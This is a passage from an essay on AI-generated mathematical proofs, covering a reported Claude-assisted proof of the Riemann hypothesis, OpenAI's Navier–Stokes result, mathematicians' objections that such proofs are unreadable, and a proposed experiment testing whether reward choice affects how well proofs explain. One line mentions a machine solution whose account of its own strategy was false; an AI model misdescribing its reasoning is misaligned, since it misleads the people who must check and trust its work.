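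Some of the idea is public. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* describes how Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement, in a simpler setting that resembles the whole numbers. Stepanov's proof needs a tool from calculus, which fails for whole numbers. Alpöge says that he replaced this tool with a series of transformations, and he credits Claude with working out how many of them the proof needed. An expert might get further with this outline than with the first million lines of code. But Alpöge admits that he has not mastered the parts Claude supplied. He took his account of them from a machine-written summary and warns that it "might make zero sense".

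He said he released only code because a written version would be unreadable, and that he intends to write the argument up properly. Early news reports put the machine-written draft at more than 250,000 pages, but he later apologized for a joke about that figure, so it is unreliable.

At the start of December, no person fully understood the proof, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award its prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, said the rules predated AI and that understanding the proof would take time. The rules require publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. Maynard said he was "super excited" by the news but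 found a proof from AI "slightly unsatisfying".

Number theorists can already use the result, because many theorems they had proved by assuming the hypothesis now hold without that assumption. To get more from it, they need to understand why the hypothesis is true. Hector Pasten, a number theorist in Chile, expects that a proof people understood would complete a partial dictionary between different branches of mathematics. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks extracting the ideas will take years.

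For now, nobody can follow the certified proof, but a rival human proof could change this. On the same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI. Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems in it, and Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* says that mathematicians are still working through it. The draft has no certificate and may be wrong.

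### The critics

Three days after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a statement about "misaligned goals" between AI companies and mathematicians. According to Vedomosti, they argue that ideas conceived by AI are never fully realised unless trained mathematicians develop them and connect them with the rest of the subject. They also fear that one generation of mathematicians will no longer pass its ideas to the next. Their concern applies even to clearly written machine proofs, which would still need a community that wants to study them.

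The Leiden Declaration, which many mathematicians endorsed in June 2026, asks authors to disclose any use of language models, look for earlier work the model failed to cite, and provide formalizations where feasible. It also makes human authors fully responsible for the correctness of what they publish.

Boldt goes further. He argues that taking responsibility for a proof requires understanding all of it, so people who publish a model's result should write the explanation themselves. They should summarize long calculations in conceptual terms, draw the figures and say how the result bears on other problems. He expects the objection that nobody demands so much of other authors. He answers that these authors did much less work to get the result, and that the rule would protect referees from large numbers of quickly made papers. By his standard, Alpöge should have kept a correct proof of the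 Riemann hypothesis from everyone else until he had learned to explain it, which seems a serious drawback.

Boldt also cites David Bessis's April essay, *The Fall of the Theorem Economy*. Bessis rejects Geoffrey Hinton's view that mathematics, like chess and Go, is a closed system of rules that AI can simply master. Like Thurston, he holds that a mathematician's real task is to create human understanding. On that view, the Navier–Stokes manuscript is unfinished as well as stylistically flawed, and Lei and Ren have been finishing it.

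Gamburd argues that the problem could get worse. Publishing a proof used to announce a result, name the people responsible and show that somebody had understood it. Earlier computer proofs, such as that of the four-colour theorem, still showed understanding, because people had devised the strategy and could explain it. Gamburd expects machines to produce proofs too intricate for anyone to grasp in a lifetime, because nothing in their training favours legible proofs. The theory of correctness rewards supports his point about the reward, but the proofs need not be illegible, as the successes with unit distances and primitive sets show.

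### The replies

New human proofs are often obscure too. Thurston's early papers helped to drive other mathematicians out of his field. Buckmaster and Alpöge posted papers on related fluid equations just before OpenAI's announcement, and Buckmaster concedes that these rushed papers, which relied heavily on AI, are not very well written either. Yet Gamburd reports that Buckmaster explained the main ideas to Terence Tao in a half-hour telephone call. Readers of OpenAI's manuscript could not question the model that found the proof, because it was not public, but this does not show that the model could not have answered them.

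Another reply is that understanding takes longer than proof. The Navier–Stokes case supports this fairly well. Constantin and colleagues found limits of the construction in September, and Lei and Ren rewrote the first part that month and the second by November. On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result, although it is unclear how much they drew on OpenAI's proof. But the reply holds only if mathematicians can understand proofs as fast as AI produces them. OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in one day, and two experienced mathematicians spent a good part of the autumn on a single one.

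Models could help make these results understandable. Strong models change their style and method when users ask, and they can handle long technical texts. When Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to look for mismatches between the Navier–Stokes paper and the code, it took about three minutes to find each of the two they describe. But somebody has to check the new text, as with any rewriting. Bastounis and colleagues point out that translating the Lean code back into English has the same problem, because somebody has to confirm that the English follows the code. Alpöge already had a machine-written summary of his proof and still did not trust his own account of the proof.

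Daniel Litt takes a more hopeful view in his essay *Mathematics in the Library of Babel*. He imagines a library in which superintelligent AI systems have already written down every possible proof. Mathematicians there could prove nothing new, but Litt thinks they would be excited and get straight to work. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* quotes him as saying his job would not change at all, since "the job now is to try to understand things."

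This is an attractive answer to the fear that mathematicians will have nothing to do, but people still do the understanding in the library, which is the critics' main point. The library would help them only as far as they could read the books. A proof of 17 million lines may contain every step and still be of little use to someone who wants to know why the result is true. Litt himself says that in First Proof's first batch the models produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage" along with their correct solutions.

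Marcus du Sautoy, a British mathematician, is hopeful for a simpler reason. He says AI helped him settle a conjecture he had worked on for 40 years, and that without it he would probably have died not knowing the answer. Many mathematicians would share that relief, and the critics sometimes write as if an answer without an explanation were worthless. Ana Caraiani, Kim's supervisor at Imperial College London, is more divided. She calls the proof of the Riemann hypothesis largely a victory for human mathematics, because it rests on structures that people built, but says it is important to know why a result is true as well as whether it is.

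### Causes other than the reward

The companies have not published enough to show that the correctness reward is responsible for these cases. OpenAI calls the Navier–Stokes system an internal model and does not say whether its training rewarded final answers, Lean proofs, graded prose or some mixture. The announcement describes the prompts only in outline. Boldt had complained in August that several reports of AI results left out the model version and the exact instructions, and he compared this to alchemists keeping their experiments secret.

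Several other things could have made the manuscript hard to read. OpenAI announced the result three days after the agents found it, which left little time for editing. Thousands of agents had worked in separate groups, and the company used its Codex assistant to pass the most useful ideas between them, which could easily produce a disjointed manuscript. The agents were assigned to settle the problem, and OpenAI mentioned no instruction to explain the answer when it announced the result. Papers written by people on these equations also tend to be long and technical.

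The origin of the ideas is also uncertain. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent years building singular flows by hand for fluids under a rough force, and Alpöge and Buckmaster had extended that work. Buckmaster believes that OpenAI's system had more information about their approach than the company admits. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the work before its release, but it cannot rule out that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. If the structure came partly from people, the proof is weaker evidence that the model discovers structure by itself, though the system still failed to present that structure clearly.

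For the Riemann proof, Alpöge steered Claude for months and then chose to release the code without a paper. The lack of an explanation reflects that choice as well as Claude's abilities, and readers cannot tell how much each contributed without seeing what Claude wrote when he asked it to explain.

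## How explanation could be tested

To find out how rewarding correctness affects explanation, researchers would have to train models that differ only in the reward and then measure how well their proofs explain. Several such measures exist, most of them from research on university teaching in which students or professional mathematicians read proofs written by people.

### Choosing the more explanatory proof

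In the simplest test, mathematicians see two proofs of the same statement and choose the one that better explains why it holds. Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Mathematicians’ assessments of the explanatory value of proofs*, used nine proofs from Philip Ording's book *99 Variations on a Proof*. All nine prove the same piece of school algebra: if x³ − 6x² + 11x − 6 = 2x − 2, then x is 1 or 4. Each of 38 mathematicians, in Auckland and at Rutgers, compared 20 pairs. The researchers turned the 760 choices into scores with the same formula that AI developers use to score human preferences.

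| Proof | Score |
|---|---|
| Factorization, written as prose | 1.52 |
| Factorization, in one line | 1.23 |
| Substitution of y + 1 for x | 1.01 |
| Contradiction | 0.78 |
| Contrapositive | 0.56 |
| Factorization, in two columns with every step | −0.18 |
| Taylor series | −0.25 |
| Picture of a cube reshaped into a box | −1.97 |
| Numerical search by computer | −2.70 |

To measure agreement, the researchers repeatedly split the judges into two random groups, used each group's choices to score the proofs, and correlated the two sets of scores. The average correlation was 0.947, close to the maximum of 1. Pure and applied mathematicians also gave very similar scores.

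This is strong agreement, but nearly everyone put two of the nine proofs, the picture and the numerical search, at the bottom, and items that far from the rest raise a correlation. The judges may have marked these two down because they doubted that either was a proof. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, found that 94 mathematicians largely accepted typical proofs as valid but split over a visual argument and a computer-assisted one. Three correct machine proofs of one theorem would probably differ much less than these nine, so judges would agree less.

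Another problem appears in the two longer factorizations, which make the same argument and differ only in detail. The scores imply that a mathematician would still prefer the prose version about 85 per cent of the time. Judges were supposed to consider how well each argument explains the result and ignore how an audience might receive it, but apparently they could not, or did not, separate the two. If one training method produced wordier proofs than another, this test could therefore show a difference in explanation even if the proofs differed only in detail.

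A forced choice also produces a ranking even when neither proof explains anything. On Lange's account, there may be nothing to explain, since little about this equation stands out. Mejía Ramos and colleagues point out that the judges could still make sense of the question, which counts somewhat against Lange, although the judges had no way to answer "neither".

An earlier study, *Diversity in Proof Appraisal* (Inglis and Aberdein, 2014), found that mathematicians disagreed widely about the aesthetics, intricacy, precision and utility of a single proof. The 112 participants read a proof of the Sylvester–Gallai theorem, which states that if finitely many points in the plane do not all lie on one line, some line passes through exactly two of them. The proof came from a book of proofs selected for their brilliance. Participants rated how accurately 20 adjectives described it, and the researchers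 combined the ratings into a score for each of the four qualities. On aesthetics, about 60 per cent of the scores fell below the midpoint and 32 per cent above it. Neither a mathematician's field nor career stage predicted the ratings.

Inglis and Aberdein extended their conclusion to "explanatory", which was not among the 20 adjectives, because an earlier survey had found that mathematicians tend to call a proof explanatory when they also find it useful, precise and free of intricacy. The link is fairly weak. If the dimensions are independent, the survey's figures imply that they account for only about a third of the variation in how people applied the word. Mathematicians could therefore disagree about a proof's beauty and precision but agree on whether it is explanatory. Comparing two proofs is also easier than rating one, as people can tell which of two rooms is warmer more reliably than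 they can name the temperature of either.

The conflict between the two studies is therefore smaller than it appears. How much mathematicians would agree about research-level proofs remains uncertain. If judges have a reader in mind despite the instructions, Mejía Ramos and colleagues expect less agreement on advanced material, because specialists and outsiders will imagine different readers.

### Questions about a proof

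Other tests ask people to read a proof and then answer questions about it. *An assessment model for proof comprehension in undergraduate mathematics* (Mejía-Ramos, Fuller and colleagues, 2012) proposes a model with seven facets for writing such questions, and illustrates it with a proof in number theory. *Proof comprehension questions* (2021), a teaching blog post from the University of Edinburgh, divides these facets into three local ones, about particular lines, and four holistic ones, about the whole proof.

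A suitable theorem to try them on is that infinitely many primes leave remainder 3 when divided by 4, as 3, 7 and 11 do. Suppose a finite list contained all such primes, and let M be 3 more than 4 times the product of every prime on the list except 3. M leaves remainder 3, so its prime factors are odd. They cannot all leave remainder 1, because their product would then leave remainder 1 too, so some prime factor of M leaves remainder 3. But no prime on the list divides M, so the list was incomplete.

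| Facet | Sample question |
|---|---|
| Meaning of terms and statements | Which is the next such prime after 11? |
| Logical status and framework | Why does the proof begin with a finite list? |
| Justification of claims | Why does 3 not divide M? |
| Main ideas | How would you summarize the proof in two sentences? |
| Modular structure | What does the argument about remainders contribute? |
| Transfer | Do infinitely many primes leave remainder 5 on division by 6? |
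| Examples | What is M if the list is 3, 7 and 11? |

Someone can answer the first three questions, and probably the last, without learning why the theorem is true. These questions mostly test whether readers can follow the text, so a proof that is easy to follow but explains little would do well on them. The questions about main ideas and transfer come closer to testing explanation.

The mathematicians consulted for the model also mentioned recognizing where a proof stops being routine and understanding why the obvious approach fails. Neither became a facet of the model, but both would be useful for assessing machine proofs. The first would show whether readers can find the difficult step when, as First Proof's referees complained, a proof spells out the routine steps and glosses over the difficult one.

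Researchers disagree about whether the facets measure different abilities. Davies (2020), in *Comparative Judgment and Proof*, had people summarize a proof and asked judges to compare the summaries in pairs. He argues that in early undergraduate mathematics, understanding of a proof varies along a single dimension. If so, a summary would reveal nearly as much as a full test. An experiment with older students gives some reason to doubt his claim.

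Fuller, Weber and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehending Structured Proofs*, tested a layout that Uri Leron proposed in 1983, which starts with an overview of a proof and leaves the details to later levels. They gave 300 mathematics students from leading American universities the same proof in either Leron's layout or the usual order. On a proof from calculus, 76 per cent of those who read the structured version picked out a good summary, compared with 63 per cent of the others. On the transfer question, 53 per cent of them answered correctly, compared with 61 per cent of the others, but this result is inconclusive because the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 22 points to a gain of about 6. On a proof about primes, readers of the structured version also did worse on transfer (38 per cent correct against 45) and on applying the proof to an example (63 against 91).

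Better exposition can help readers say what a proof does without clearly helping them use it. A proof-grading reward that favoured clear signposts could therefore raise scores for summaries without improving explanation. The students' own reports of understanding could not replace a test either. About three quarters of those who read the calculus proof said they understood it fully. In one group, 72 per cent said so, but 61 per cent answered the transfer question correctly.

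### Solving a problem that the proof did not treat

A transfer test fits the working definition of an explanatory proof best, because it asks readers to extend what they have read. For example, readers of a proof about the sum of the odd numbers could try to find the matching sum for cubes. If explaining means producing understanding, as D'Alessandro and Lehet hold in *A Noetic Account of Explanation in Mathematics*, a test on readers comes close to measuring explanation itself. Philosophers such as Steiner hold that a proof can be explanatory whether or not anyone understands it, so on their view readers' success is only evidence that the proof explains.

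Able readers can solve the new problem without help from the proof, so some readers should see only the theorem. If 30 per cent of them solve the problem, compared with 45 per cent of those who read a proof, the proof's contribution is 15 percentage points.

The choice of problem can also decide the result. A question about cubes favours the proof that builds a square from layers, since readers can adapt that construction to a cube. Test writers who had seen the machine proofs could unintentionally write questions that suit one of them. They should write the questions before seeing those proofs, working from the theorem and several known proofs, and then remove any question whose answer appears in a machine proof.

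Transfer measures whether a reader can reuse something in a proof, which need not be the reason the theorem is true. Coordinates are a general method, so a student who reads a proof by coordinates may solve the next geometry problem the same way and gain only practice in algebra. The proof would still pass the test as explanatory. Problems with a much longer calculation but a short underlying idea would reduce this effect, though they may be hard to find.

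Researchers should also test readers again after a delay. *Multimedia resources designed to support learning from written proofs* (Roy, Inglis and Alcock, 2017) compared 21 students who studied an e-Proof, which adds recorded commentary and highlighting to a written proof, with 28 who studied the plain text. After 15 minutes of study, both groups scored about the same on a comprehension test. When they retook it two weeks later, the e-Proof group's score fell by 2.8 points out of 18 and the other group's by 1.3. An earlier survey had found that students liked e-Proofs. An eye-movement study suggested a reason for the poorer retention: readers of e-Proofs put in less effort when they were not listening to the commentary. Readers may find a proof clearer when it is organized for them but remember less of it.

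### Language models as readers

Researchers can give the same tests to a weaker language model far more cheaply than to people. People cannot forget a proof once they have read it, but researchers can start a fresh copy of the model each time, give it one proof, another proof or none, and compare its success on an identical problem. Developers could also use the improvement from a proof as a training reward, much as Cetin and colleagues rewarded a teacher model for its effect on a student model.

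But the model's gain may differ from a person's for several reasons:

- The model may know the idea already. If the bare statement is enough to make it recall a textbook proof, reading another adds little, and an excellent explanation will get a low score.
- Long calculations cost it less. A person can hold only a few new things in mind at once, whereas a model can look back over thousands of words and repeat a calculation with different numbers. An opaque proof could therefore help the model a good deal and a tired reader hardly at all.
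- It may share habits with the model that wrote the proof, particularly if both come from one company. Phrases that mean little to people could still help it.

A test with model readers should include several unrelated models. Running one model a thousand times measures that model's gain precisely, but it doesn't capture how a thousand students would differ in what they know and how they think. Researchers should also check on a subset of theorems whether the proofs that help models most also help people.

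Using a model to judge a proof adds further risks. Petrov and colleagues list known biases of such judges towards their own writing, longer answers and answers in a particular position. Having the model read the proof and then solve a transfer problem with a definite answer avoids most of these biases.

### Removing a hypothesis

Another test is to have a system identify which assumptions a theorem needs and what goes wrong without them. This is close to Steiner's demand that readers see how "the theorem collapses" when they replace the object it concerns. His example was a proof that √2 is irrational. If √2 were a fraction a/b, then a² would equal 2b². But the prime 2 appears an even number of times in the factorization of a² and an odd number of times in that of 2b², so the two cannot be equal. With 4 in place of 2, both counts are even and the proof fails, as it should, because √4 is a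 whole number. With 3 in place of 2, readers can count threes instead and get a new theorem, that √3 is irrational.

The Sylvester–Gallai theorem suits the test well. The proof starts with the smallest distance between any of the points and a line that misses it but passes through at least two others. If that line contained three of the points, another point and line would be closer still. A reader who understands this can explain why the theorem requires a finite number of points. With infinitely many, there may be no smallest distance, and the theorem can fail. It fails, for example, for the set of all points with whole-number coordinates, where any line through two of them passes through infinitely many.

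However, a proof can stop working while the statement remains true. The argument that infinitely many primes leave remainder 3 when divided by 4 does not work for remainder 1, because a number that leaves remainder 1 may have no prime factor that does. For example, 21 leaves remainder 1, but its factors, 3 and 7, both leave remainder 3. Other proofs show that infinitely many primes do leave remainder 1. The test should therefore ask separately whether the proof still works, which shows what the proof depends on, and whether the statement is still true, which shows what the theorem depends on.

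Readers can also score well by matching symbols or by guessing that every assumption is necessary. To prevent this, *An assessment model for proof comprehension in undergraduate mathematics* suggests giving readers a poor choice of M and asking why the proof would not work. Suppose someone forgets to leave out 3 when forming M. If the list contains only 3 and 7, M is 4 × 21 + 3 = 87, or 3 × 29. The only prime factor that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4 is 3, which is already on the list.

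For Lean proofs, a program can produce part of the answer key by deleting each hypothesis in turn and recording which lines the kernel rejects. This shows where that proof uses each hypothesis, but not whether a better proof could do without it.

### Studies of machine-made texts

Researchers have begun to use some of these methods on texts that AI systems produce. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) tests systems that translate Euclid's proofs into Lean. Reviewers saw two anonymous formalizations beside the original, for 30 propositions from the first book of the *Elements*. They preferred the new method's version for mathematical transparency in 63 per cent of comparisons and for overall quality in 62 per cent. With 127 comparisons on each question, the transparency figure has a margin of about plus or minus 8 points, and more if answers varied systematically between reviewers. The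 study is a good model for hiding a proof's source from reviewers. But it aimed for faithfulness to Euclid, which a translation can achieve without making an opaque proof any clearer.

*Explorable Proofs* (2026) tested how well readers understood a proof. In its system, a language model translates a written proof into Lean and links the two versions, so that readers can go through the steps, try their own examples and trace what each step depends on. In a study of 16 people, those who used these features answered comprehension questions more correctly and in more detail than readers who had the proof and a chatbot. An instructor also preferred their descriptions of the proof. The study compared ways of reading a proof and did not test whether one proof explains more than another.

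Models can also write the questions, but the questions need checking. In the mathematical-reading experiments of *GenLimitLib* (2026), models including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra drafted multiple-choice questions about research papers and a library of formal proofs. In a separate audit, GPT-6 Astra rejected 206 questions as incorrect and two as impossible to verify. The experiments then used the same questions whatever information a reader received. Keeping the questions fixed is the right way to compare sources of information, but multiple-choice questions about a paper's content test transfer only if they are written to do so.

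### Training one model in three ways

None of these studies varies the reward. An experiment that did would start from one reference model and train copies of it in three ways, or arms:

- The correctness arm earns a correctness reward for whole proofs.
- The proof-grading arm earns a proof-grading reward.
- The transfer arm earns the correctness reward plus a bonus for how much an accepted proof helps readers to solve a related problem.

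Training produces too many proofs for people to read, so weaker models would read them to determine the bonus in the transfer arm. People would read only the proofs in the final test. The prover must not see the related problems, or it could put their answers in the proof. All three arms need the same training problems, number of training steps and penalty for drifting from the reference model, since, according to the theory, the penalty affects the mix of proofs. Chance also affects which proofs training reinforces, so each arm needs several separate runs.

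Researchers would choose theorems that appeared after the models' training data ends and that students can follow. Each arm and the reference model would attempt every theorem several times, and experts or Lean would check the attempts. The researchers would then pick one correct proof at random from each source, because picking the best would hide how the model usually writes. Using only theorems that every source has proved keeps the comparison fair, but it favours easier theorems. If structure helps mainly on hard problems, the experiment could miss some of its effect.

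Researchers should also control for length, because longer proofs give readers more to work with and may take longer to read. Every source should get the same word limit. But an explanatory argument sometimes needs the extra words, as with the solution about rooks, and cutting it to fit could remove the explanation, so researchers should also report the result without a limit.

All the proofs should appear in one format with no sign of their source. *Are Aesthetic Judgements Purely Aesthetic?* reports that mathematicians' aesthetic judgements tend to conform to those of others, so judges should not see each other's verdicts. They also need a precise question, because "explain" has several uses, as D'Alessandro notes.

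Each model would write two proofs of a theorem, one when asked only for a proof and one when asked to show why the theorem is true. This would distinguish the explanation a model gives unprompted from the explanation it can give when asked. Experts would have to check the second proof as carefully as the first, because a proof with sound technical steps can include a false account of its strategy, as one First Proof solution did.

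Mathematicians could compare the same proofs directly. Mejía Ramos and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of ten judgements per item. Sixty theorems, with one proof from each of the three arms, would give 180 proofs. These would need 1,800 judgements, or 20 from each of 90 mathematicians. The judgements would also show whether experts' choices predict what readers gain, which First Proof's marks for exposition cannot show.

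### How many readers it would take

Suppose that 40 per cent of readers solve the related problem after a proof from one arm and 55 per cent after a proof from another. These are plausible levels for students, since Fuller and colleagues found between 38 and 61 per cent correct on their transfer questions. Researchers usually want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference (80 per cent power) and a 5 per cent chance of reporting one that does not exist. The number of readings each arm needs is then

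n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.55 × 0.45) / (0.55 − 0.40)² ≈ 170.

The value 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent significance level and 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. Comparing all three pairs of arms, with a stricter significance level for each comparison, raises n to about 227.

Even 170 readings per group would take about 1,150 hours in total. The test has nine groups: six from combining three arms with two kinds of request, two for the reference model, and one for readers who see only the statement. That makes 1,530 readings of 45 minutes each, the time that Roy and colleagues allowed for study and the first test.

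The formula applies only if every reading is independent. If each reader takes four proofs from the same arm, a strong student raises that arm's score four times. If one person's results have a correlation of 0.2, the number of readers must rise by a factor of 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6, to about 272 per arm. Giving each reader proofs of different theorems from all the arms avoids much of this increase, because a strong student then raises every arm's score.

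Reusing the same theorems is a bigger problem, because a reward might improve explanation a great deal for some theorems and not at all for others. Suppose the true gain averages 15 points but varies between theorems with a standard deviation of 20 points. With 20 theorems and 170 readings per arm, the chance of detecting the average gain falls from 80 per cent to about 57 per cent. Adding theorems helps more than adding readers. Getting back to 80 per cent takes about 560 readings per arm with 20 theorems, but only about 220 with 60 theorems.

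A gain of 15 points may be optimistic too. Detecting a rise from 40 to 45 per cent would take more than 1,500 readings per arm. Researchers could use model readers to help choose theorems and questions beforehand, to avoid wasting people's time on problems that everybody or nobody can solve.

### What the results would mean

Comparisons with the reference model test whether reward training changes how well correct proofs explain why a result is true, and comparisons between the arms test whether the choice of reward matters.

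| Result on correct proofs | Prediction it would favour |
|---|---|
| Readers gain as much from the reference model as from the correctness arm | Correctness training leaves the mix of explanatory and opaque proofs as it was |
| Readers gain less from the correctness arm than from the reference model | Correctness training favours proofs that were already common, and these were mostly opaque |
| Readers gain more from the correctness arm than from the reference model, and about as much as from the transfer arm | Structure arises from correctness training and reaches the reader |
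| The transfer arm leads on plain requests, but the arms are level when users ask for the reason | Correctness-trained models can state the structure but do not volunteer it |
| The transfer arm leads on both kinds of request | Explanation needs a reward of its own |
| The proof-grading arm leads on local comprehension questions but not on transfer | Grading the steps improves legibility more than explanation |
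| The transfer arm leads with model readers but not with people | The prover has learned to help models in ways that do not help people |

Results in which two arms look equal need the most caution. With 170 readings per arm, the margin of error on a difference is about 10 points either way, so the arms could still differ. Narrowing the margin to 5 points would take about 750 readings per arm.

If the transfer arm did not lead at all, that alone would not show that correctness training already produces all the explanation a model can give, because the model readers might have been a poor guide during training. Researchers could also train a second correctness arm without the drift penalty. If the theory is right, this arm's proofs should explain less than the penalized arm's where opaque proofs led at the start, and more where explanatory proofs led.
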